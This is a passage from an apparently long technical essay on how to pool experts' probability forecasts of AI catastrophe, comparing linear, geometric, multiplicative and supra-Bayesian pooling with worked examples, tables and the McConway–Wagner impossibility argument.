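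Conversely, Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that if the members of a group share a likelihood for the data, and certain regularity conditions hold, the geometric pool with non-negative weights that add up to one is the only formula that satisfies the requirement. The most important condition, as Roche (2019) puts it in *Composite Bayesian inference*, is that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that outcome. This must refer to the calculation before rescaling, because the rescaling constant depends on every outcome in the partition.

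Genest's theorem is weaker support for averaging than it first appears, because it concerns probability densities for a quantity, and its uniqueness result doesn't carry over to a single yes/no question. With three experts, for example, a planner could take the median forecast instead. Agreed evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so it shifts the median by that amount too, and the median satisfies external Bayesianity just as well as the average does. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that meet the requirement, including versions of geometric pooling in which the weights vary with the experts' opinions. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions that rule out these versions as technical, and doubt that the conditions are compelling in their own right.

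Dietrich and List also argue that external Bayesianity makes sense when experts interpret the same information differently, because any new evidence then reaches all of them. It makes much less sense when each expert has private information. Suppose every member of a climate panel starts with a much lower probability for some event, then raises it to 90% based on separate evidence. The panel has more evidence than any one member, so the group's probability should be above 90%. Geometric pooling returns 90%, because it always preserves the experts' probabilities when they agree on the whole partition. Roche makes the same point about the weights, arguing that requiring them to add up to one amounts to assuming that the experts' information overlaps as much as possible.

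The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, so they were closer to the shared case than most experts are. But the proof also requires them to agree on how probable each piece of evidence is under each outcome, and people with rival threat models may not. A test showing that an AI can copy itself might alarm someone who accepts the power-seeking account, while someone who sees AI as normal technology may think the result almost equally likely whether or not catastrophe follows.

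### Mennen's objection

Alex Mennen considers external Bayesianity a fault in any rule that treats the experts alike. If two experts gave different probabilities to a piece of evidence, observing it gives some information about which expert is more reliable, and a planner who keeps equal weights ignores that information.

In the example above, the reweighting formula from linear pooling raises the 50% expert's weight to 0.66. Averaging the updated log-odds with the new weights gives about 65%, but updating the original pool gives 57%, so the order of pooling and updating matters again. Geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity here only if the planner ignores what the finding shows about the experts, whereas linear pooling requires the planner to take it into account.

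Jaime Sevilla answered that a planner should change the weights after learning something about the experts, but that pooling their forecasts doesn't provide any such information. Mennen replied that the finding itself provides it. If each expert represents a threat model, Mennen has the stronger argument, because a finding to which one model gave a higher probability than the other is evidence about which model is right. Sevilla's position is easier to defend when the experts share a model and differ in judgement, because a single successful prediction is weak evidence of whose judgement is better.

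### Sensitivity to low forecasts

The practical case for averaging log-odds is that the result responds to how low a low forecast is. Sevilla imagines a fairly uncertain outsider who says 10% and an insider whose privileged information supports a very low figure. The last row of the table extends this example.

| Insider's forecast | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
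| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.000% | 0.03% |

With equal weights, each tenfold drop in the insider's forecast divides the pooled odds by about 3.2, the square root of ten. The pool therefore reflects the strength of the insider's evidence however low the forecast goes.

Mennen thinks the example is unfair because it adds the assumption that the more extreme forecaster is better informed. Neither rule uses that assumption, and a planner who knew it was true should give that forecaster more weight. Sevilla replied that the argument works just as well if the two forecasters are equally knowledgeable, since discarding the information in the lower forecast still seems wrong.

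The disagreement is over whether extreme forecasts usually reflect more knowledge. In the discussion under Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Mennen suggested that they would if people tend to ask forecasters questions that look like a coin toss to someone uninformed. It takes expertise to justify moving far from 50% on such questions, so the forecasts furthest from 50% will on average come from those who know most. That might explain why averaging log-odds has done well on ordinary forecasting questions.

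AI catastrophe isn't obviously a question of this kind. An uninformed person might start at 0.1% because nothing like it has happened, and need evidence to get up to 10%. Someone else might start at 50% and need evidence to come down. The two sides in the 2023 study also started from different probabilities. A low figure could therefore reflect a lot of evidence or hardly any.

Averaging the log-odds is dangerously sensitive to an extreme probability when that probability reflects hardly any evidence. Toby Ord gives the example of two surveyors who inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other at 1 in 10 trillion. Ord thinks nobody should sleep there, but averaging the log-odds puts the chance of collapse at only about 1 in 3 million. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%.

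### Independent errors

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* looked for a situation in which averaging the log-odds would be right. In the reader's model, all the forecasters start from the same prior and see a good sample of the real evidence, which alone would lead them to the correct probability. But each also accepts some false evidence, which is equally likely to point either way and is independent across forecasters. Since evidence adds to the log-odds, each forecaster reports the true log-odds plus random noise.

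Suppose the correct probability is 1%. Half of the forecasters accept false evidence that multiplies their odds by ten, and the other half accept false evidence that divides them by ten. The first half report 9.2% and the second half 0.10%. The errors cancel on the log scale, so averaging the log-odds recovers 1%. The average of the probabilities is 4.6%, and adding more forecasters of both kinds doesn't improve it. These reports are close to the two experts' 10% and 0.1%, so the experts' disagreement is consistent with a correct probability near 1%.

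Mennen pointed out that the model does not justify the rule for a small number of forecasters. With one forecaster, averaging the log-odds just returns that person's report, which a planner who knows about the noise shouldn't accept unadjusted. If the report is 1%, the correct figure could be 9.2% or 0.10%, and a planner who considers these equally likely should say 4.6%. The reader agreed but maintained that with many forecasters the average log-odds would approach the truth and the average probability would not. The median would also approach the truth.

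For AI, the difficult assumption is that experts' errors are independent, because experts who share a threat model also share its mistakes. If the power-seeking argument is flawed, the flaw probably raises the estimates of everyone who accepts the argument, and recruiting more of them won't cancel the error. Twenty-two participants divided between two worldviews may have closer to two independent errors than twenty-two, and Mennen's correction matters a lot when there are only two.

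### A forecast of zero

Linear pooling keeps the pooled probability at least as high as each expert's probability multiplied by their weight, but geometric pooling does not. If a single expert gives catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, the geometric pool is also zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. This holds even if that expert has 1% of the weight and everyone else says 50%.

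*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and presents it as a merit, because it lets each member of a group block any outcome they detest. That may suit a group whose probabilities represent what its members want, but in risk assessment it lets the most overconfident person decide the answer.

A forecast of 100% also forces the pool to 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, both products are zero and the formula gives no answer. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for experts who give every outcome a positive probability.

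A planner can replace the zero with a small number, but the pooled probability then depends heavily on which number they choose. If the other report is 10%, replacing the zero with 1 in 1,000 gives 1.04%, and replacing it with 1 in a million gives 0.03%. The person who wrote 0% may only have meant "well under 1%", and their report doesn't show which replacement is closer to what they believe. The choice matters less in a larger panel. If 99 people say 10% and the hundredth says one in a trillion, the pooled probability is still 7.9%, although an exact zero from the hundredth would make it zero.

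Engineers who combine data from several sensors to track aircraft or ships face a similar choice. A sensor sometimes misses a real target and sometimes registers one that isn't there. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) reports that geometric pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, and linear pooling to false alarms. An expert who has never taken a threat model seriously is like a sensor that misses a target, and one who sees a threat that doesn't exist is like a sensor that raises a false alarm. Which rule is safer depends partly on which mistake the planner expects and which would do more harm.

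### Splitting catastrophe by threat model

The result of geometric pooling depends on how the outcomes are partitioned, and for rival threat models the choice of partition can change the pooled probability severalfold. Suppose catastrophe could come by route A, a power-seeking AI system, or by route B, gradual disempowerment. Only the route that produces a catastrophe first counts, so the outcomes are mutually exclusive. Two experts agree on the total risk but disagree about how much of it comes from each route.

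| | Route A | Route B | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Linear pool | 10.05% | 10.05% | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geometric pool, yes/no question | | | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geometric pool, three outcomes | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 3.4% |

If the planner asks only whether there will be a catastrophe, both experts say 20.1%, and the pooled probability is also 20.1%. If the planner asks about the three outcomes, the geometric mean for each route is √(0.2 × 0.001) = 0.014, far below the ordinary average of 0.1005. Both experts give "no catastrophe" a probability of 0.799, so its geometric mean is also 0.799. Rescaling the three means to sum to 1 moves most of the probability lost by the two routes to "no catastrophe", and the total risk falls to 3.4%. The linear pool gives a total risk of 20.1% with either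 partition.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a milder example with two weather forecasters. Both put the chance of no rain at 50%, but they disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their probabilities for heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the chance of no rain slightly above 50%. The effect is small because the forecasters' figures for each kind of rain differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 200 in the AI example.

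Marginalization requires that merging outcomes before or after pooling give the same result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that linear pooling meets this requirement and geometric pooling does not. By Hölder's inequality, splitting an outcome under geometric pooling never raises its pooled probability, and lowers it unless the experts agree on how the outcome divides. Every additional route that the experts dispute therefore makes catastrophe look less likely. If three experts each give 20% to a different one of three routes and 0.1% to each of the others, they all put the total probability of catastrophe at 20.2%, but geometric pooling gives 2.2%.

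Splitting the safe outcome has the opposite effect. Suppose two experts each put catastrophe, as a single outcome, at 20.1%, but "no catastrophe" is divided into a future where AI progress stalls and one where it continues under human control. If one expert gives these futures 79.8% and 0.1%, and the other reverses the two figures, the pooled risk of catastrophe rises to 78%, although neither expert has changed their estimate of it. Anyone who can choose the partition can therefore move the pooled figure a long way up or down.

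Mennen's earlier example, in which asking about B and C as well raises the pooled probability of A, has the same cause on a smaller scale. Sevilla replies in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* that the problem comes from merging outcomes, because Bayesian updating itself is not well defined after the merger. For example, suppose both experts accept that a finding is four times as likely if route A is coming as it is under either of the other outcomes. Expert 1's total risk rises from 20.1% to 50.1%, while Expert 2's rises only to 20.3%. Although they agree about the evidence for each route, they disagree about how strongly it supports "catastrophe".

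Sevilla's reply defends the rule's consistency well. But external Bayesianity requires the experts to agree about the evidence, and they agree only when the planner keeps the routes separate. A planner who adopts geometric pooling for the sake of external Bayesianity therefore has a reason to use the three outcomes, and must then accept 3.4%. Sevilla leaves open how finely a planner should divide the outcomes in general.

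Whether 3.4% is absurd depends on why each expert gave the other's route 0.1%. Expert 1 might have studied power-seeking for years and put down a token figure for gradual disempowerment without considering it, and Expert 2 might have done the reverse. The low figures would then contain no information, but pooling would still count them as strong evidence against both routes. If each expert would defer to the other on the unfamiliar route, the risk is 20% for each route and 40% in total, about twelve times the pooled figure. Such inattention is quite plausible, given how few of Field's respondents were familiar with instrumental convergence.

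But the experts may also have real evidence against each other's routes. Suppose both started with the probabilities of route A, route B and no catastrophe in the ratio 20 : 20 : 79.9, for a total risk of 33%. Expert 1 then found evidence that made route B 200 times less likely relative to the other outcomes, and Expert 2 found equally strong evidence against route A. Their reports would then match the table. A planner who accepts both findings should conclude that neither route is likely, so a large drop below 20.1% is sensible. Geometric pooling counts each finding at half strength on the log scale, dividing each route's odds relative to no catastrophe by about 14 instead of 200. If the two findings are independent, the planner should count both in full, which gives a ratio of 0.1 : 0.1 : 79.9 and a total risk of 0.25%.

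## Treating the experts' numbers as evidence

In supra-Bayesian pooling, a planner treats the experts' probabilities as observations, much as a doctor treats test results, instead of averaging them. The planner asks how likely the experts would be to give these particular numbers if catastrophe were coming, and how likely if it weren't.

The calculation begins with a prior, which is the planner's own probability of catastrophe before hearing from anyone. The planner also needs two likelihoods: the probability of receiving this exact set of reports if catastrophe is coming, and the probability of receiving it if not. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior:

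posterior odds of C = prior odds of C × P(reports | C) / P(reports | not C)

For example, a planner might start with a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hear estimates of 10% from one expert and 0.1% from another. The planner thinks the experts had a 2% chance of giving this pair of answers if catastrophe is coming and a 4% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 38, and the posterior is about 2.6%.

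The experts' numbers affect the result only through the likelihoods. An expert who would say 10% in any circumstances provides no information. If an expert tends to give higher figures when the danger is lower, a high figure from that expert should reduce the planner's probability.

The idea goes back to Winkler in 1968 and Morris in 1974, and Lindley, French, and Genest and Schervish developed it in the 1980s. The person who does the updating is called the "supra Bayesian". *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) credits the term to Lindley and allows this person to be real or fictitious, and inside or outside the group. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) describes the method as simply what Bayesianism requires when the evidence includes other people's beliefs.

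### Two reports of 50% that imply 100%

Toby Ord gives an example in which every average is wrong. Someone shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and deals one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell a planner the probability that C will win. Both say 50%.

A player with the King would have said 0%, so neither A nor B has it, and C is certain to win. Under Bayes' rule, the prior probability that C has the King is one in three. Two reports of 50% are certain if C has the King and impossible otherwise, so the posterior is 100%, whereas any average of the two reports is 50%.

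If A and B were instead reporting the chance that a fair coin will land heads, the right answer would be 50%. No formula that uses only the two numbers can be right in both cases.

Jaime Sevilla replied that the card players' information is related in an unusual way. He is right, because if C doesn't have the King, exactly one of the other players does, and their reports can't both be 50%. A planner who treated the reports as independent would reason that each report of 50% is twice as likely if C wins. That would raise the odds from 1:2 to 2:1, or 67%, which is still wrong. Real experts' information is rarely related in this way, but a planner still needs to know how it is related and can't learn that from their reports.

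### When the experts' evidence overlaps

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, derive an exact formula for experts who start from the same prior and have partly overlapping evidence. Let L be the log-odds of the shared prior. Each expert observes a signal X, which has a normal distribution with variance σ². Its mean is +μ if catastrophe is coming and −μ if it isn't. Dividing one normal density by the other and taking the logarithm leaves 2μX/σ², because the squared terms cancel. An expert who sees X therefore reports log-odds of L + 2μX/σ². If m is the average of the reported log-odds and X̄ is the average signal, then

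m − L = 2μX̄/σ²

Now let r be the correlation between any two experts' signals, given the outcome. The experts are interchangeable, so the planner needs only the average of the n signals. Its mean is still +μ or −μ, but its variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Replacing σ² with this variance gives the strength of the combined evidence, and adding the prior gives the answer:

pooled log-odds = L + n(m − L) / (1 + (n − 1)r)

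The experts have moved an average of m − L from their starting point. The formula multiplies this distance by n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent experts the group is equivalent to. If r is zero, the group counts as n experts and the planner adds up all their evidence. If r is one, it counts as a single expert and the answer is m, the same as geometric pooling with equal weights. Experts with equally good and perfectly correlated evidence would all report the same number, and language models with near-identical estimates come close to this. So when reports differ, geometric pooling is only the limit as r approaches one.

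Overlap quickly reduces the value of a large panel. With a correlation of 0.5, 22 experts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most two.

The result also depends on where the experts started. The table applies the formula to reports of 10% and 0.1%.

| Shared prior | Independent evidence (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | Limit as r approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.011% | 0.23% | 1.04% |
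| 10% | 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.04% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.06% | 1.04% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.3% | 1.04% |

In the column for independent evidence, the planner's answer depends on the prior the experts shared. If both started at 10%, the one who still says 10% has found no evidence either way, and the one who now says 0.1% has found strong evidence against catastrophe, so the planner should say 0.1%. If both started at 0.1%, the sceptic has found nothing and the worried expert has found strong evidence of danger, so the planner should say 10%. If both started at 1%, their findings almost cancel, so the planner should stay close to 1%.

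The formula requires evidence of equal quality. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that when normally distributed evidence differs in quality or overlap, the right answer is still a weighted sum of log-odds, but the weights need not be equal or add up to one. For example, if one expert has seen all of a second expert's evidence and more, the second expert's weight should be zero.

When experts' evidence is partly shared and partly private, weighting their log-odds can fail to give the correct probability. Suppose two experts with a prior of 50% both see a test result that favours catastrophe by four to one, and each also has a private result that favours safety by three to one. Each expert's odds are 4/3, so both report 57%. A planner who knew all the evidence would count the shared result once and both private results, which gives odds of 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or 31%. Both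 reports are above 50% and the correct answer is below it, so no positive weights on the log-odds can produce it. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated evidence that was half shared and half private and found that no single multiplier of the log-odds always gave the correct probability.

The planner can do better by asking the experts for their reasons. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, the planner learns from these reasons which evidence the experts share, and so can count each piece once. The benefit is greatest if any evidence shared by two experts is shared by all of them. In that case, with a correlation of 0.5, each additional expert contributes half an expert's worth of new evidence, and 22 experts are worth 11.5 independent ones instead of 1.9. To encourage experts to give reasons, Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying them according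 to how much they improve the forecast of a supervisor who has committed to ignoring any number given without reasons.

### Experts who never shared a prior

People with rival threat models may have started from different probabilities. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg show how to correct for this when the priors are known and the evidence is independent. The planner divides each expert's odds by that expert's prior odds to isolate the expert's evidence, then multiplies the planner's own prior odds by the results. If the worried expert started at 10% and still says 10%, and the sceptic started at 0.1% and still says 0.1%, neither has reported any evidence, so neither number should change the planner's probability.

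The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study comes fairly close to this. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 0.75, and the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies them by 1.2. A planner who treated these as two independent findings would multiply their own odds by 0.9, lowering a prior of 5% to 4.5%. This is only an illustration, since the figures are group medians and the participants read much of the same material. But it shows how little new evidence the final estimates contain if the initial estimates count as priors.

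But those initial estimates already reflected years of reading and experience. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that a person's prior can contain expertise. Someone who has handled many similar coins may begin by suspecting that a new coin is fair, as though they had already seen it tossed several times. The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly might rest on experience of this sort, and so might the worried group's view of what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. A planner should divide the priors out only if they put the difference down to temperament rather than experience. Aumann, whom Baccelli and Stewart quote, thought that reconciling people's probabilities made sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if their priors differed innately.

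### Multiplying the odds

When the evidence is independent and the shared prior is 50%, L is zero and the formula reduces to multiplying the experts' odds:

pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ

This is multiplicative pooling, or upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". With a prior of 50%, an expert's log-odds measure all the expert's evidence. Geometric pooling averages this evidence, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains, whereas multiplicative pooling adds it up.

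The two rules also satisfy different requirements about updating. Geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that reaches all the experts. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) describes a counterpart, which Dietrich and List call individualwise Bayesianity, for evidence that reaches only one expert. It requires that updating that expert before pooling give the same result as updating the pool afterwards. Multiplicative pooling meets this requirement because multiplying one expert's odds by a factor multiplies the pooled odds by the same factor. With two equally weighted experts, geometric pooling multiplies the pooled odds by only the square root of that factor.

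Tammet and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tests of a model. It fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test and 18 of 20 in the other. Starting from a flat prior, each test produces a probability distribution for the model's failure rate. Multiplying the distributions gives the same result as seeing 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is correct if the tests used different tasks. Geometric pooling gives the same result as seeing 15 failures in 20 tasks, which is more cautious and avoids counting the same tasks twice if the tests may have overlapped.

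For a yes/no question about AI catastrophe, the bigger problem is the 50% prior. Two experts who both say 10% would, by this rule, imply 1.2%, because each has apparently found nine-to-one evidence against catastrophe. But if both started at 1% and raised their estimates on independent evidence, the correct figure is 55%. Tammet and colleagues give the corrected rule for two experts with a shared prior π:

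pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

Without the correction, the planner counts the prior twice.

Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025) argues for multiplying the odds without starting from independent evidence. In its example, a reader is 40% confident that candidate X will win an election and then finds a columnist who says 80%. Splitting the difference gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives 73%. The reader must then adjust related beliefs, for example about whether candidate Y will win. Under a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization, the reader keeps the same probabilities of Y winning if X wins and if X loses, and uses the new figure for X to recalculate the overall probability of Y winning.

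Suppose the reader finds a second columnist, who gives Y a 60% chance of winning. It shouldn't matter which column the reader sees first. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, the reader starts with a 30% chance that both candidates win, 10% that only X wins, 20% that only Y wins and 40% that neither does. Multiplying the odds brings Y's chance to 72% in either order. Splitting the difference brings it to 59% if the reader starts with the column about X, and to 63% if they start with the one about Y.

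Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplying the odds is the only rule that always passes this test and meets four other conditions. The result must change continuously with the reports, stay the same if the two people swap reports, and be 50% when both say 50%. It must also rise if one person says 50% and the other raises their probability.

The condition about two reports of 50% is doubtful for AI catastrophe. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend it by arguing that two people with no opinion don't acquire one by pooling, but someone who says 50% may well have a strong opinion. If two people independently moved from 1% to 50%, their combined evidence supports 99%. The corrected rule with a prior of 1% gives this answer, and it also passes the order test and meets the other three conditions. The argument therefore supports multiplying the odds, but the choice of 50% as the neutral starting point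 comes from an assumption that a planner can reasonably reject.

### Uncertainty about which threat model is right

So far, the experts' evidence has concerned catastrophe directly, but a planner can also include uncertainty about which threat model is right. If exactly one model is right, the posterior is again a weighted average of the risk under each model, and the planner now updates both the weights and the risks on the reports. This becomes linear pooling if two conditions hold. First, whenever a model is right, the expert who holds it has given the correct probability and the other experts have nothing to add, so the risk under each model is that expert's number. Second, the reports give no evidence about which model is right, so the weights stay fixed. The second condition can fail if, for instance, a sceptic says one in a trillion and the planner starts to doubt the reasoning behind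 the sceptic's model.

Tammet and colleagues give an example where averaging is exact. Someone asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. The probability that the answer is yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other. If the two cities are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. Multiplying the odds would be a mistake, because the two figures aren't separate pieces of evidence about the same city.

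The planner can combine both kinds of pooling when several experts share a model. Suppose two alignment researchers accept the power-seeking account. Given that account, both started at 5% and found independent evidence, and one now says 10% and the other 20%. The corrected multiplication rule gives 34.5% if their account is right. A third expert, who sees AI as normal technology, says 0.1%. If the planner gives each model a probability of one half, and the experts' reports don't change those probabilities, the overall risk is 17.3%. Averaging the two researchers' figures and then averaging across the models would give only 7.6%.

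Using the wrong rule can make the pooled probability less accurate. Tammet and colleagues tested the rules in simulations, using a logarithmic score on which answering 50% every time gets zero. In a setting like the Cambridge example, averaging the probabilities was correct and scored 0.060 per question, while multiplying the odds scored −0.025. With independent evidence and a 50% prior, multiplying the odds was correct and scored 0.415, compared with 0.326 for averaging the probabilities. Geometric pooling came between them both times, with 0.058 and 0.345. However, the reports in the independent setting never fell below 5%, and the rules differ much more when one report is 0.1%, so geometric pooling may be a less safe compromise than these scores suggest.

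### When an average matches the Bayesian answer

A pooling rule is Bayes-compatible if it gives the same answer as supra-Bayesian updating. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that linear pooling isn't Bayes-compatible in an important case. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a planner who regards two people as experts. The planner would adopt the first expert's probability, x, after hearing only from the first, the second expert's probability, y, after hearing only from the second, and the midpoint of x and y after hearing from both. This planner must be certain that the two experts will never disagree.

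The proof is short. A coherent probability equals the average of the probabilities that one might move to after learning more. When the planner has heard only x, the expected midpoint of x and y must therefore be x, so the expected value of y given x is x. By the same reasoning, the expected value of x given y is y. It follows that E[xy] equals both E[x²] and E[y²], and so

E[(x − y)²] = E[x²] − 2E[xy] + E[y²] = 0

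A squared difference is never negative, so it can average zero only if x and y are always equal.

Pettigrew and Weisberg say that Zhang has extended this result to every rule that always gives an answer strictly between two different reports, provided there are finitely many possibilities. Geometric pooling for a yes/no question is one such rule. The problem is that evidence from two good sources sometimes justifies a probability outside the range of their reports, while an average always falls within that range.

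The theorem assumes that a planner would adopt either expert's number after hearing it alone. A planner who is unsure which of two threat models is right wouldn't do that, so the theorem doesn't undermine the case for averaging across them.

Geometric pooling can match the Bayesian answer when the experts report a probability for every possibility, not just for the event of interest. Baccelli and Stewart prove this for experts who share a prior and each learn, with certainty, that some possibilities are false. The planner must also know what each expert could have learned.

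The card game meets these conditions if A and B report probabilities for all six possible deals. Suppose A has the Jack and B has the Queen. A gives 50% to each of the two deals in which A has the Jack, and B gives 50% to each of the two in which B has the Queen. Only one deal is possible according to both players, and in that deal C has the King. Geometric pooling gives zero to any deal that either player has ruled out, so it correctly gives C a 100% chance of winning. Linear pooling still gives C a 50% chance.

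The rule works here because any expert can veto a possibility by giving it zero probability, and these experts do so only when they know it is false. The same veto causes a lot of trouble when an expert is overconfident. The weights make no difference as long as none is zero and they add up to one. If several possibilities survive, all the experts give them the same relative probabilities as the shared prior, and averaging the logarithms preserves those proportions.

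The result is of limited practical use for AI. Experts with rival threat models may not share a prior and seldom rule out a future with certainty. A planner could treat their evidence as ruling out possibilities by including every test result and observation in the partition. But as Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge, the planner could then infer exactly what the experts had observed from their probabilities. The planner could update on those observations directly.

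### Where the likelihoods would come from

A doctor can look up how often a test is positive in people with and without a disease, but nobody has comparable data on what experts say in the years before an AI catastrophe. The likelihoods in supra-Bayesian pooling are therefore judgements, like the weights in linear pooling.

There are also many likelihoods to specify. If each expert can give one of ten answers, two experts can produce 100 different pairs of reports, and a planner preparing for all of them needs two likelihoods for each pair. With ten possible answers each, the 22 participants in the 2023 study could produce 10²² different sets of reports. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* notes that most early work on estimating quantities avoided this problem by assuming that the experts' errors followed a joint normal distribution with known correlations. The formula for overlapping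 evidence similarly simplifies the problem by replacing all these likelihoods with a shared prior and one correlation. But someone has to choose those two numbers, and for reports of 10% and 0.1%, the choice can move the answer from 0.011% to 10%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg agree that a person who can update directly on someone's stated opinion should do so, but they point out that people often haven't formed the probabilities this requires, which is partly why they recommend a simple rule. The rule still relies on assumptions about priors and evidence, and Tammet and colleagues say that choosing a rule in practice may require calibration data, estimates of how the sources' errors are related, and records of which evidence the sources have reused. Experts' answers to ordinary forecasting questions can supply some of this information, but their errors may be related differently on next year's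 AI benchmarks than on catastrophe.

The planner's view of the threat models can also affect the likelihoods. One planner may think that widespread alarm among alignment researchers is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, because the researchers study the systems closely. Another may think it equally likely either way, because people who already fear AI are more inclined to enter the field. If both planners start with a 1% probability of catastrophe and then learn of such alarm, the first planner's probability rises to 4.8% and the second's stays at 1%.

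## What no pooling rule can do

Linear pooling with fixed weights can give different answers depending on whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. Geometric pooling avoids that fault, but its answer depends on how finely the planner divides the outcomes. Mathematicians have proved that the only formulas with neither fault are those that copy a single expert. Their proofs start from a few requirements that each look reasonable alone and work out what they imply together.

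### The requirements

In the table, P₁, …, Pₙ are the experts' probabilities, P is the pooled probability, and A and B are any events.

| Requirement | In words | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity on one event | If everyone gives an event the same probability, so does the pool | If P₁(A) = … = Pₙ(A), then P(A) = P₁(A) |
| Unanimity on everything | If everyone agrees about every event, the pool matches them | If P₁ = … = Pₙ, then P = P₁ |
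| Zero preservation | If everyone considers an event impossible, so does the pool | If Pᵢ(A) = 0 for every i, then P(A) = 0 |
| Event-by-event pooling | Only the reports on an event affect its pooled probability | P(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)) for some function D_A |
| Marginalization | Merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result | If A and B exclude each other, pooling the reports on "A or B" gives P(A) + P(B) |
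| External Bayesianity | Updating on agreed evidence before or after pooling gives the same result | Pool(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = Pool(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ, where ᴸ means "updated on evidence with likelihood L" |
| Preservation of independence | If everyone treats two events as independent, so does the pool | If Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B) for every i, then P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) |
| No dictator | The pool doesn't always copy the same expert | There is no i such that P = Pᵢ whatever the experts report |

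Elkin and Pettigrew motivate event-by-event pooling with the example of a coin toss, where the pooled probability of heads shouldn't depend on what the experts think about this year's global temperature. As Dietrich and List report, McConway proved in 1981 that requiring event-by-event pooling is equivalent to requiring marginalization. If a planner can merge everything except A into "not A" without changing the pooled probability of A, then only the reports on A can matter.

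The next table shows which rules meet which requirements when there are at least three outcomes, the weights are fixed and at least two experts have some weight. Multiplicative pooling here means multiplying the experts' probabilities and rescaling.

| Requirement | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity on one event | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity on everything | Yes | Yes | No |
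| Zero preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Event-by-event pooling and marginalization | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Only for evidence that rules outcomes out |
| Preservation of independence | No | Only with four outcomes or fewer | Only with four outcomes or fewer |
| No dictator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Supra-Bayesian pooling has no column because it guarantees none of these properties. Its result depends on the planner's prior and likelihoods. *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004) shows that even unanimity can fail for good reason when the experts have separate evidence.

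### Why three outcomes force an average

McConway in 1981 and Wagner in 1982 showed that the only rules that satisfy both event-by-event pooling and zero preservation are weighted averages with the same weights for every event. This result holds when there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule has to work for any probabilities the experts might report.

The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. If every expert gives B zero probability, their reports on "A or B" are the same as their reports on A. Zero preservation makes the pooled probability of B zero, so A and "A or B" have the same pooled probability. This holds whatever the experts say about A, so the same function pools reports on A and reports on "A or B". Swapping A and B shows that this function, D, also pools reports on B.

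Now let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for A, and y the list for B. The pooled probability of "A or B" is the sum of the other two, so

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

The third outcome is essential because it takes up the remaining probability, which lets x and y vary separately. Cauchy noted in 1821 that a continuous function with this property must be a weighted sum. Here we don't need to assume continuity, because probabilities are never negative, which also rules out negative weights. If everyone is certain of an event, everyone gives its negation zero probability, so the pool must also be certain of the event and the weights must add up to one.

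The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because the reports on catastrophe then determine the reports on "no catastrophe", and the two pooled probabilities only have to add up to one. Averaging the log-odds achieves this, and on a yes/no question it meets every requirement in the table. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, state the condition for the argument to hold as having more than four events. A yes/no question has exactly four: catastrophe, no catastrophe, the certain event that one or the other happens, and the impossible event that neither does.

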